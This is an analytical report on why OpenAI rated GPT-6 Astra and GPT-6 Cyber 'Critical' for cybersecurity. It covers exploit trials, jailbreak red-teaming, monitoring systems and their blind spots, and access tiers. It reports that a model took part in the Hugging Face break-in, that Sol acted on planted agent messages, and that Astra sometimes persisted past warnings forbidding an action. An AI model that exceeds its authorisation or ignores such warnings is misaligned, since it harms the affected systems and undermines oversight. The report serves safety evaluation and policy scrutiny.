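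Sandbox Bench comes closest to the wording of the Critical threshold, since all but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. OpenAI based the targets on software it uses internally: runtimes that execute code, parsers that read files, and proxies that control what leaves a network. Astra broke four of five runtimes, five of fourteen parsers and one of three proxies. Sol broke one runtime. OpenAI noted that its security does not depend on these components, because stronger barriers surround them. Still, a developer whose model can break nearly half of these components has good reason to strengthen the barriers around them.

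The system card lists scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold for biology, but not for cybersecurity. The automated tests therefore show that Astra was much more capable than Sol, but not whether it had crossed the cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI had to use judgment and rely largely on the expert-supervised trials.

### A browser and an operating system

In these trials, OpenAI's security experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in real, widely used products. A human researcher who works with an AI agent normally suggests ideas, points it toward promising parts of the program and stops it from pursuing dead ends. Here the experts could only supervise for safety and check the results, which made the trials a fair test of whether Astra could work "without human intervention", as the threshold requires.

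Astra received a goal, the product's source code, working copies of the product and common research tools. It could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 subagents, which are AI agents that report to the main one. OpenAI ran it at a very high reasoning setting.

In the browser trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and had a working exploit after 29 hours. The exploit escaped the browser's sandbox, which isolates code from web pages from the rest of the computer, and could run commands on the machine. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

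Only the second success was against a fully protected browser. The only intervention OpenAI describes is that the experts sent Astra back to work on a new target, the official version, which they could have given it at the start. OpenAI doesn't mention any technical help.

The operating-system trial took less than 12 hours. Astra found several unknown flaws in the core of a hardened system and built an exploit that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. An attacker needs some access to a computer before using this kind of exploit, so it is less dangerous by itself than the browser exploit. OpenAI's 1 September announcement describes an exploit combining several flaws, while the system card describes one that used only a single flaw Astra had found.

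Afterward, Astra wrote reports and fixes for the flaws, and OpenAI sent the findings to the products' maintainers. The company withheld the product names and configurations because some systems might still be vulnerable. That is a sound reason, but without those details outsiders can't check how well protected the targets were. OpenAI also wrote that the targets included a browser and an operating system, so there may have been others. If Astra failed against any of those, its success rate would be lower than these two results suggest.

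### Irregular's tests

Irregular, the outside laboratory that had tested OpenAI's earlier models, reported more mixed results. On FrontierCyber, its test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let someone without an account read and change data in a widely used database system.

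However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser trial. Irregular tested the models without internet access, whereas OpenAI let Astra search the web, use dozens of subagents and work for a total of 41 hours. The two organisations may also define "fully hardened" differently. Either way, Irregular's result suggests that Astra could not reliably break the best-defended systems.

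Irregular also tested longer attacks that require many steps in sequence. Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, compared with 6 scenarios and 27% for Sol. These results are the closest published evidence on the second Critical condition, which requires a model to plan and execute a new kind of attack against a hardened target. But they fall well short of showing that Astra met that condition, because the scenarios were exercises and the system card does not describe their defences.

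On 22 shorter challenges, Astra averaged a 100% success rate in vulnerability research and in simulated network attacks, but only 52% in evasion (avoiding detection), which an attacker would need on a network with active defenders. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. That saving could matter as much as the higher success rate to an attacker who wants to run many attempts.

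The evidence for the first condition is strong on most points. Astra produced working exploits for unknown flaws in real products, with hardly any human help. The evidence is weaker on the requirement for "many hardened real-world critical systems", because OpenAI has described two successes against hardened products and reported none against systems such as power grids or hospital networks. The rating is still a reasonable inference, since a model that can break a current browser and an operating system within days can probably break other products of similar strength. The Safety Advisory Group had to decide that this inference was good enough.

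### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI planned its safeguards around two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could develop exploits or attack hardened systems with it, or the model could take a harmful action that nobody had authorised.

To study misuse, the company worked through three catastrophes:

- an exploit that spreads by itself from one machine to the next through a widely used system
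- the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- an intrusion into the international financial system that does billions of dollars in damage.

For each, OpenAI asked how much Astra would reduce the skill, time and money an attacker needs. It looked at whole campaigns as well as individual requests, because an attacker can split a project into steps that each seem harmless and spread them across several accounts.

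Because Astra was open to the public, OpenAI's case had to rest mainly on refusals and monitoring, not on limiting access to trustworthy people. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the public version reviews code for security problems and writes fixes, but refuses requests such as creating a proof-of-concept exploit. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of these exploit tasks and 7.4% of tasks that imitate an attacker to test an organisation's defences. The strong benchmark scores that OpenAI published on 1 September came from the version for vetted defenders in Daybreak Blue, which refuses fewer requests.

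OpenAI also trained Astra to withstand jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, while Sol refused 59%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, pointed out that Astra still complied with 8.5%. OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models and had turned off the other safeguards for the test, so this figure does not show how often harmful requests would succeed in practice. But an attacker can try many prompts, so refusals alone would be a poor defence for a Critical model.

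Astra's average cybersecurity safety score was slightly worse than Sol's on difficult conversations taken from ordinary use (0.970 out of 1 against 0.983) and slightly better in realistic simulations of agents at work (0.997 against 0.985). The training seems to have helped most against people who set out to defeat the model.

Astra's refusals are backed by the same monitoring as Sol's. Two AI systems screen conversations and block dangerous answers, and in some higher-risk settings detectors also monitor the model's internal activity. For users outside the trusted-access programme, the monitors block some work that has legitimate uses, such as large-scale automated vulnerability searches and building exploits that combine several flaws.

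OpenAI can also act against accounts. When an account passes a set level of risk, automated systems review it more closely, and sometimes a person does too. The company may then add monitoring, switch the account to a stricter version of Astra that refuses most work with both offensive and defensive uses, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the account. A business that offers Astra to its own customers can attach an identifier to each one, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the others.

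To test the protections, OpenAI used at least 200,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for jailbreaks. Its testers could see Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which made their job easier than an outside attacker's. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer led to working exploits. Four private testing firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious break.

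This is better evidence than OpenAI had for Sol. Human experts at the UK AI Security Institute had broken Sol's protections in every round. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, including Astra, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. It relies on monitors and account reviews to catch the people who succeed.

### Safeguards against unauthorised actions

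The Hugging Face break-in had shown that the second danger was real. OpenAI tested whether Astra was more likely than Sol to stay within limits, and in most respects it was. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many alerts for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Another test put a message board in the model's working environment, where messages that appeared to come from other agents encouraged it to do something improper. When Sol found the board, it tried to communicate with the supposed agents 84% of the time and carried out the improper action 52% of the time. Astra tried to communicate 27% of the time and never carried out the action.

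Astra did less well in a test of whether it obeys a warning that forbids an action. At its highest reasoning setting, it persisted in 17.4% of runs. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the controls that would stop many such attempts in practice. Even so, a model that can break into computers and sometimes works around minor warnings needs outside supervision.

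OpenAI provides that supervision with a monitoring system like the one it uses internally. The system checks Astra's reasoning, its actions and the rest of the conversation for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, such as by deleting data or moving private files without permission. If it finds a serious problem, it can pause or end the task. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be able to review what happened and let the work continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

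The monitoring runs while Astra works, so Astra can do damage before the system reacts. For some API requests, the monitor cannot link separate steps in a single record or pause the task automatically. Astra's written reasoning is also a less reliable guide to its behavior than Sol's, because Astra has more control over what it writes. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* treated this as the central tension of the release.

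OpenAI set stricter rules for internal use. It encrypted the saved versions of Astra and limited access to them. A new version had to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it as a coding agent, and OpenAI then restricted its use for an initial period. Monitors covered all work in which Astra used tools, and they could alert staff to stop it. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

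OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The company had switched those safeguards off during the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI put controls on Astra's internal use as much in response to that failure as to the model's new rating.

OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes slow or stop harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. At first, a few testers responsible for critical infrastructure, including the US government, got access to Astra's full cybersecurity abilities. Other defenders had to wait for Daybreak Blue to expand.

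### The dispute over releasing a Critical model

Many readers of the press would have expected OpenAI not to release a Critical model. In December 2025, Axios described Critical as the level at which models are "unsafe to be released publicly". GRC Report's *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Threat as Next-Generation Models Advance*, which drew on the Axios story, said the threshold "would prohibit public release". In his 2025 commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the original four-level scale to mean that OpenAI should not train a critical model any further.

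The 2023 version of the framework did forbid OpenAI to release models that still scored too high after safeguards, and to continue developing those that still scored at the top level. OpenAI removed those limits in April 2025. Under the version in force in September, OpenAI may release a Critical model if the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and the company's leadership finds them sufficient. According to the system card, both steps took place, so OpenAI followed its rules as far as release is concerned, and the press accounts were wrong on that point.

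The rule that OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified Critical-level standards is harder to apply. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework lacked those standards in April 2025, and OpenAI still had not added them when it released Astra.

OpenAI instead strengthened its controls during August and paused work that did not comply with them. On 28 August, with new requirements in place, it restarted the large training run it had paused. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical. By OpenAI's account, the necessary safeguards existed by then, so the halt rule did not require it to stop any work.

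OpenAI took some precautions before it had to, including the August pauses, which delayed the release by weeks. But the company decides both when a model becomes Critical and when its own standards are good enough. It could avoid a formal halt by not rating a model Critical until it was ready to declare those standards good enough. There is no sign that OpenAI did this deliberately with Astra, but the rule doesn't prevent it.

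OpenAI had already faced criticism for how it interprets its own policy. In February, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex violated SB 53, a California law that holds developers to the safety plans they publish. They disagreed over the requirement for safeguards on internal use, which OpenAI called ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", as Fortune (2026) reported. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Their objection to the Codex release is also relevant to Astra, because OpenAI was again judging its own compliance with a rule it had left partly undefined.

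OpenAI staff publicly argued that the company could give the public a useful model while keeping Astra's most dangerous skills from nearly everyone. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told reporters at a briefing that Astra's abilities would help defenders find and fix serious weaknesses, but could make attackers more effective without the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, described the model's abilities at the same briefing in the terms of the company's plain-language summary.

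The July break-in lends some support to the argument about defenders. Forlini reported that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack, but the models refused to help, and Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model. Strict refusals can leave a victim without help during an emergency. But this supports giving vetted defenders access more than it supports a general release, since the public version of Astra refuses much of the same work.

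Another argument for release is that a developer may achieve little by holding back alone. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. It reasoned that a pause by one company while others carried on "could result in a world that is less safe", Axios reported. The framework's clause on rivals' models addresses this situation, but OpenAI did not invoke it in its release announcements. It based its defense of the release on its own safeguards, which is the more demanding standard.

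Outsiders can only partly check that defence. The full Safeguards Report must estimate the risk that remains after all the protections, but OpenAI published only a summary, leaving out details that might help attackers. In the summary, OpenAI gives many test results and admits several weaknesses, but does not state how much risk it thought remained or how well each safeguard had to perform to be acceptable. Readers can therefore see that Astra was better protected than Sol, but not how close OpenAI came to deciding against the release.

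## The evidence for rating GPT-6 Cyber "Critical"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber two months after Astra and gave it the same "Critical" rating. The new model is Astra with further training in security work, such as finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits for them and probing websites' defences. Like GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber before it, the model is built for tasks that OpenAI's general models usually refuse. OpenAI also trained it to stay within authorised limits, obey a researcher's restrictions and report its results accurately.

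A specialised cybersecurity model may refuse fewer requests than a general one, as well as being more skilled. In August, Axios reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while Sol, the model OpenAI made it from, responded to 1.5%. This difference should not affect a Preparedness Framework rating, because OpenAI tests for the rating with refusals largely removed. One of the most striking numbers from the launch rose only because the model stopped refusing, so it is not evidence for a Critical rating.

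### New tests and Astra's rating

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber itself rather than simply reusing Astra's scores, and published results in both the announcement and the system card. *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (Park, 2026) compared them for a Korean forum of AI developers. The scores alone do not show how much the Safety Advisory Group relied on them and how much it relied on Astra's existing rating.

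Astra's Critical rating came close to settling GPT-6 Cyber's. A specialised model does not automatically warrant its parent's rating, because further training can damage existing abilities, and GPT-5.6-Cyber had done worse than Sol on two tests. But GPT-6 Cyber shows no loss large enough to matter. It did better than Astra on most security tests, and it scored 82.95% to Astra's 83.24% on ExpertSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks unrelated to security. To rate GPT-6 Cyber below Critical, OpenAI would have had to show that the extra training had removed the abilities it was meant to improve, or withdraw Astra's rating.

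The expert-supervised trials in which Astra broke into a browser and an operating system are therefore also evidence for rating GPT-6 Cyber Critical. The new results add to that evidence, though some are much more directly relevant to the Critical definition than others.

### ExploitGym

OpenAI had already tested Astra on ExploitGym, which contains 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome, and the kernel (the core) of Linux. For each flaw, the model is given an input that triggers it and has to turn that input into a working attack on a remote target.

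GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, or roughly 420 exploits, and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, or roughly 280. The difference is 16.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 51%. OpenAI cited the 51% figure in the first paragraph of its announcement. When ExploitGym was new and had 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 of them, or about 13%.

Most of the latest improvement came with the new base model. As Park pointed out, Astra scored 42.4% on the same test when OpenAI reduced its refusals, so 10.3 of the 16.4 points were there before the specialised training began. That training added the other 6.1 points, compared with the 1.8 points that separated GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol in the previous generation. Astra scored zero with its ordinary safeguards on.

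OpenAI also ran a version of ExploitGym that turned on more of the protections found on real systems. GPT-6 Cyber scored 36.9% and Astra 29.7%. GPT-6 Cyber's score was about a quarter lower than on the standard version and Astra's was 30% lower, so the specialised training seems to have helped a little more where the defences were stronger. The "Critical" threshold concerns hardened targets, so this is the most relevant ExploitGym result. It still cannot establish the rating, because the test uses only known flaws, which the model does not have to find.

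GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, so it failed to exploit about half of the flaws. These failures don't rule out a Critical rating, because an attacker needs only one working exploit to get in and the Critical definition sets no minimum success rate.

### How far GPT-6 Cyber is ahead of Astra

OpenAI claims in its announcement that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. The table shows the tests that both models attempted.

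| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws | 42.4% | 48.5% | +6.1 |
| ExploitGym, more protections on | Exploit known flaws despite stronger defences | 29.7% | 36.9% | +7.3 |
| ExploitBench, internal version | Exploit recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its engine | 39.0% | 42.0% | +3.0 |
| SRE-Bench | Analyse programs without their source code | 88.0% | 92.8% | +4.8 |
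| Web penetration test | Find flaws in web applications without their source code | 32.0% | 40.3% | +8.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in two browser engines | 85.4% | 87.0% | +1.6 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 33.3% | 31.3% | −2.1 |

These scores are best compared only with one another. Astra's 88.0% on SRE-Bench, for instance, is lower than the 99.2% OpenAI published in September, presumably because the earlier figure counted the best of four tries.

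OpenAI's claim holds for six of the seven tests, but the leads are modest. On SEC-bench Pro, the lead is about three flaws out of 183. The exception is FrontierCyber, the only test in the table run by an outside laboratory, Irregular. Astra solved 96 of its 288 challenges and GPT-6 Cyber solved 90. That difference could easily be chance, so the result is best read as a tie.

A tie on FrontierCyber carries some weight because, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the test uses real systems, grouped by how difficult Irregular expects them to be, and is designed to detect changes in capability as models advance. It showed a large change between Sol and Astra but almost none between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. Irregular has added 62 challenges since September, and Astra's total has risen by only ten, which suggests that the new challenges are harder than the originals.

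The widest gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra at the launch was on RemoteExploitBench, a new test that OpenAI included in both its charts and its argument for a specialised model. The model has to use known vulnerabilities to attack business software, such as GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, that OpenAI installs in a controlled environment. GPT-6 Cyber completed 94.7% of the tasks and failed one, so the test probably has 19. Astra scored zero because it refused every task, even with its refusals reduced. The result is a good reason for security teams to want GPT-6 Cyber, but it doesn't show whether Astra could have done the same work. It also adds little to the case for Critical, since the vulnerabilities were already known.

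### The Linux campaign

Real software provides better evidence. On 4 November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system for finding, exploiting and patching flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs on most of the world's servers and, in modified form, on Android phones. Groups of AI agents search the code for possible flaws. Later stages check whether each one is real and exploitable, and write a patch.

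In one run, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. Each exploit lets someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 vulnerabilities with the same research software, according to Bot Mutiny.

The agents had to find the flaws themselves because discovery is the first stage of the system, although the word "reproduced" could suggest that OpenAI gave the model a list of known flaws, as in ExploitGym. Some of the flaws may not have been zero-days. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that people were already publicly discussing a third of them. If the maintainers knew of that third, roughly 630 exploited flaws remain that could count toward the Critical threshold. Even a small fraction of that number would be a lot of zero-days for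 a human research team to find.

The run cost $1.2 million at the prices OpenAI charges customers for computing. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, put this at about $1,280 per exploited flaw. That figure divides the cost of the whole run by the number of exploited flaws, so it includes failed attempts and patches, but not the work of the people who built the system.

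Volume and price are more obviously relevant to the High threshold. The more important facts for Critical are that the exploits worked, many of the flaws were new, and the system ran without human guidance. People designed the system and chose Linux as the target, but the framework allows for both.

The agents also developed at least ten previously undocumented exploitation techniques, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). This is evidence of the originality that the second Critical condition requires, but the condition also requires a complete attack, and exploiting a kernel flaw is only one step of that.

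OpenAI's system produced a patch for each of the 948 flaws, and the company says the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly. Fadilpašić's headline that the model "found and patched" the flaws is slightly premature, because a patch protects users only once the maintainers have accepted it and users have installed it.

### The Firefox campaign

GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity, one grade below the most serious. It showed that another 30 flaws, already known, were more dangerous than earlier reports had said. Bot Mutiny adds that Mozilla began putting fixes in place soon after it was notified, and cites a Crypto Briefing report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security advisory for Firefox 159.

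The 81 new flaws are zero-days. They are also in a browser, the standard example of a hardened target, and Mozilla, not OpenAI, graded their severity. However, OpenAI describes evidence of each flaw and a test that reproduces it, which is what Mozilla's engineers need to fix the flaw but falls short of the "functional" exploit that the Critical definition requires. A flaw in one part of a browser usually leaves an attacker inside the sandbox, with more barriers between them and the rest of the computer.

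The 30 known flaws cannot count as zero-days, but they called for a skill that Sol had lacked. In July, OpenAI blamed Sol's failure to build complete exploits partly on poor judgment about how an attacker could use a crash. A model needs that kind of judgment to show that a flaw is worse than its discoverers believed.

### Testing the evidence against the definition

The first Critical condition requires working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems. The table compares the main results with the parts of that condition that are easiest to check.

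| Evidence | Flaws unknown to the maker | Working exploits | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | No | Yes, for 48.5% | Individual programs and components |
| RemoteExploitBench | No | Yes, for 94.7% | Business software in a test environment |
| Linux campaign | Probably about two thirds | Yes, 948 | One kernel, attacked from an existing account |
| Firefox campaign | 81 | Not described; the model supplied tests that reproduce the flaws | One browser |
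| Astra's expert-supervised trials | Yes | Yes | One browser and one operating system |

Among GPT-6 Cyber's own results, only the Linux campaign combines new flaws with working exploits on a large scale. Whether it satisfies the condition depends mostly on whether "many" systems in the framework means many products or many machines. All 948 exploits target one product, the Linux kernel, but one good exploit could reach a great many critical systems that run it, including servers in hospitals, banks and power companies.

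The second interpretation fits the purpose of the framework better, because the damage from an exploit depends on how many important machines it works on. But it is hard to apply in practice, because Linux users choose which parts of the kernel to include and which protections to turn on. A flaw in a rarely used component may affect few machines, and an exploit that works on one configuration may fail on a more heavily protected one. The total of 948 therefore does not measure how many hardened systems the exploits would work on.

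Another difficulty is that the condition covers every level of severity. The Linux exploits, like the one from Astra's operating-system trial, work only for an attacker who already has some access. The Firefox flaws were of high severity but not the highest. Evidence for the most severe kind comes mainly from Astra's browser exploit and the database flaw that Astra exploited in Irregular's tests.

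On a strict reading of the definition, OpenAI has not yet shown that GPT-6 Cyber is Critical, though that does not make the rating wrong. Together, the two models' published results include complete zero-day exploits for a browser and at least one operating system, and Irregular's work adds several more products. It is hard to say confidently that these amount to "many". Irregular also saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. GPT-6 Cyber solved slightly fewer of Irregular's challenges than Astra did, so the totals do not suggest that its specialised training changed this.

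A precautionary reading follows the framework's instructions to treat test results as a lower bound and weigh all the evidence together. Astra's two break-ins already made it likely that the model could defeat other well-defended products, and hundreds of new kernel exploits make this even more likely for GPT-6 Cyber. Waiting for proof would mean building zero-day exploits for one important product after another, each of which would be dangerous if it leaked. On this reading, GPT-6 Cyber is Critical, and the remaining doubt is a reason for stronger safeguards.

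The precautionary reading is more sensible for a company deciding how to protect a model it already has. But it blurs the distinction OpenAI drew in August between concluding that a model has reached the threshold and being unable to rule it out. To make the firmer claim more convincing without helping attackers, OpenAI would only need to publish how many hardened products it had tested its models on and how many they had broken. It could leave out the products' names.

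### Evidence on complete attacks

A model can also be rated Critical under the second condition, and the evidence for this has become stronger since the launch. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it has built so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the attack in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. AISI turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the test.

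Designers of such simulations usually plant a route for the attacker to discover, and a model that succeeds may do little more than follow it. AISI planted none in Zero Energy and gave the network stronger security controls than its earlier simulation of a small company had. The models found their own way in without human help. This comes much closer to the second condition than the practice scenarios behind Astra's September rating did.

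Two gaps remain. AISI describes the network as more secure, which may not mean hardened in OpenAI's sense, and a model could combine familiar methods well enough to find a route the designers overlooked without devising a new strategy. AISI's result also concerns Astra, so it supports GPT-6 Cyber's rating only because the two models are similar. They are similar enough for the result to count, but the first condition remains the better basis for the rating.

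### Why GPT-5.6-Cyber was only "High"

Like the November discoveries, GPT-5.6-Cyber's discoveries in August included hundreds of kernel flaws and, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, a database flaw that could allow remote code execution. But most of the August flaws came without a working exploit, whereas GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 of the Linux flaws it found.

The parent models differ in the same way. Sol never completed an exploit when OpenAI tested it on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that this gave defenders an opportunity that might narrow as models improved. Less than two months later, Astra built a complete browser exploit.

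The Linux campaign complicates this account, because Sol exploited 166 kernel flaws with the same software as GPT-6 Cyber. If a large number of working kernel exploits were enough for a Critical rating, Sol would probably deserve one too, but OpenAI had rated it High. OpenAI may have underestimated Sol in July because it did not yet have tools this good. The other possibility is that no number of exploits for one kernel makes a model Critical, and that the ability to break other hardened products separates Astra and GPT-6 Cyber from Sol. The second explanation fits OpenAI's stated reasons for both ratings better. If it is right, the kernel exploits, the most publicised result of the November launch, support the Critical rating but are not enough to establish it.

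## Who may use GPT-6 Cyber, and under what safeguards

Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are both rated Critical, but anyone can use Astra, while only customers chosen by OpenAI can use GPT-6 Cyber. Greater capability explains little of this difference, since the two models' test scores are close. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber better at long tasks with many steps. A serious attack is such a task, so this advantage may have contributed to the restriction, but it hardly accounts for the difference in access.

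A likelier reason is that GPT-6 Cyber agrees to do offensive work that Astra refuses. OpenAI has said that it trains its Cyber models to refuse less often when a task could serve attackers as well as defenders, Shao reported. If willingness decides who gets access, OpenAI should also have restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated only High. It did:

| Rating | Refuses most offensive work | Agrees to most offensive work |
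|---|---|---|
| High | GPT-5.6 Sol: public | GPT-5.6-Cyber: vetted customers |
| Critical | GPT-6 Astra: public | GPT-6 Cyber: selected vetted customers |

Access differs completely between the two columns but very little between the rows. The four models fit the explanation well, though they are a small sample from one company.

The contrast is also less stark than it looks, since OpenAI keeps Astra's fullest cybersecurity abilities for vetted defenders.

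### How often each model agrees to help

OpenAI measures willingness with a set of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as combining several flaws into one exploit, getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. The table shows how often each model completed them. The Hacker News reported the figures for Sol and the two Cyber models in August.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
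|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The test records whether a model responds to a request, so the 95% does not mean that 95% of GPT-5.6-Cyber's exploits would work.

Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier of OpenAI's vetted-access programme, raised Sol's rate on this test by only half a percentage point. Axios described the tier in August as access to Sol without the "system-level" cyber guardrails, meaning the filters that OpenAI runs around the model. Nearly all of the refusals on this test must therefore come from Sol's own training, so OpenAI needed a model with different training to offer customers help with these tasks.

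A public user who wants Astra to build an exploit has to get past both the model's refusals and the filters around it. A Cyber model has few refusals, so most of the protection has to come from choosing users carefully and monitoring what they do.

GPT-6 Cyber may complete somewhat more or fewer of these requests than GPT-5.6-Cyber did. But if it refused as often as Astra, it would be of little use to the penetration testers OpenAI built it for.

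### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Daybreak is another name for Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme of identity checks that OpenAI started in February 2026. In April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI added further levels of access for people willing to do more to prove they were legitimate defenders. OpenAI introduced the division into Blue and Red in August.

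Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models, with safeguards adjusted for defensive tasks such as finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a patch works. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue. Red adds the specially trained Cyber models, which customers can use to research vulnerabilities, confirm that an exploit works and test security by imitating an attacker.

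A hospital that finds a suspicious program on its network could use Blue to work out what the program does and which machines it has reached. If the hospital then hired a security firm to try to break in and show how far an intruder could get, the firm would need Red.

Blue is still useful to the hospital despite the low completion rates, because most of the hospital's work is very different from the requests in that test. For example, Blue relaxes the monitoring that can stop ordinary users from running large automated searches for vulnerabilities.

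Individual applicants must verify their identity and meet OpenAI's account security requirements, while organisations go through an intake and eligibility review. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most enterprise teams to begin with Blue and requires separate approval for Red. According to the software directory TrustList, organisations with Red access must also use single sign-on, which routes every login through the organisation's own identity system, and that system must require a second proof of identity.

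Not everyone at an approved organisation can use the models. On OpenAI's programming interface (API), only the organisation's administrators can see or change the Daybreak controls. An administrator must turn on Daybreak for a specific project and then turn on the specific model. TrustList reports that requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also specify Red access. A developer elsewhere in the company is therefore unlikely to use the model by accident.

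Customers in both tiers may work only on systems, accounts, networks and data that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI also tells them not to give third parties access or enable Daybreak for products that their own customers use. Otherwise, an approved company could build a hacking service on GPT-6 Cyber and sell it to people OpenAI had never vetted.

Approval also does not remove every technical restriction. OpenAI still applies its usage policies and other safeguards to all Daybreak work, and its troubleshooting advice for approved users covers "unexpected cyber safety messages". In Blue, the model is still trained to refuse most offensive requests. In Red, few such refusals remain, and what is allowed depends much more on whether the customer has permission to test the target.

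OpenAI can check a customer's identity far more easily than it can check that permission. A penetration tester's contract may cover some of a client's servers and exclude others, and the model usually has only the tester's description of those limits.

### The terms at launch

OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Red customers, who can use it through the API or Codex. Under OpenAI's onboarding guide, every Red organisation is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber has a further requirement, which TrustList describes as an additional approval.

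By default, the API accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from networks that OpenAI has approved, Riley reported. A stolen access key would therefore not work from a thief's home network. The words "by default" suggest that OpenAI allows exceptions, and some customers will probably need them, since security consultants often work from a client's premises. Each exception weakens this protection. Riley mentions the rule only for API requests, so it may not cover Codex, where the login checks would matter more.

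OpenAI also created a separate Red group for organisations that defend critical infrastructure. These organisations have a strong claim to early access because attackers who reach a power grid or a water system can endanger the public. They are also attractive targets, and an attacker who stole an account from one of them could both use GPT-6 Cyber and see the systems being defended.

OpenAI said it would extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers "over the coming weeks". On the same day, it began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to every customer in the tier, nearly three months after that model's launch. OpenAI therefore planned to widen access to the Critical-rated model faster than it had for the High-rated one. The experience it had gained with Red customers in the meantime partly justifies the faster schedule, but a few weeks is a short time to learn how people might misuse a new model.

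### Checking for misuse without keeping the prompts

Some business customers have a guarantee called Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI deletes their prompts and the model's answers after processing each request. Security firms have reason to want this because their prompts may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's systems. The guarantee also makes misuse harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers looked at each interaction separately, while some serious risks become visible only across several.

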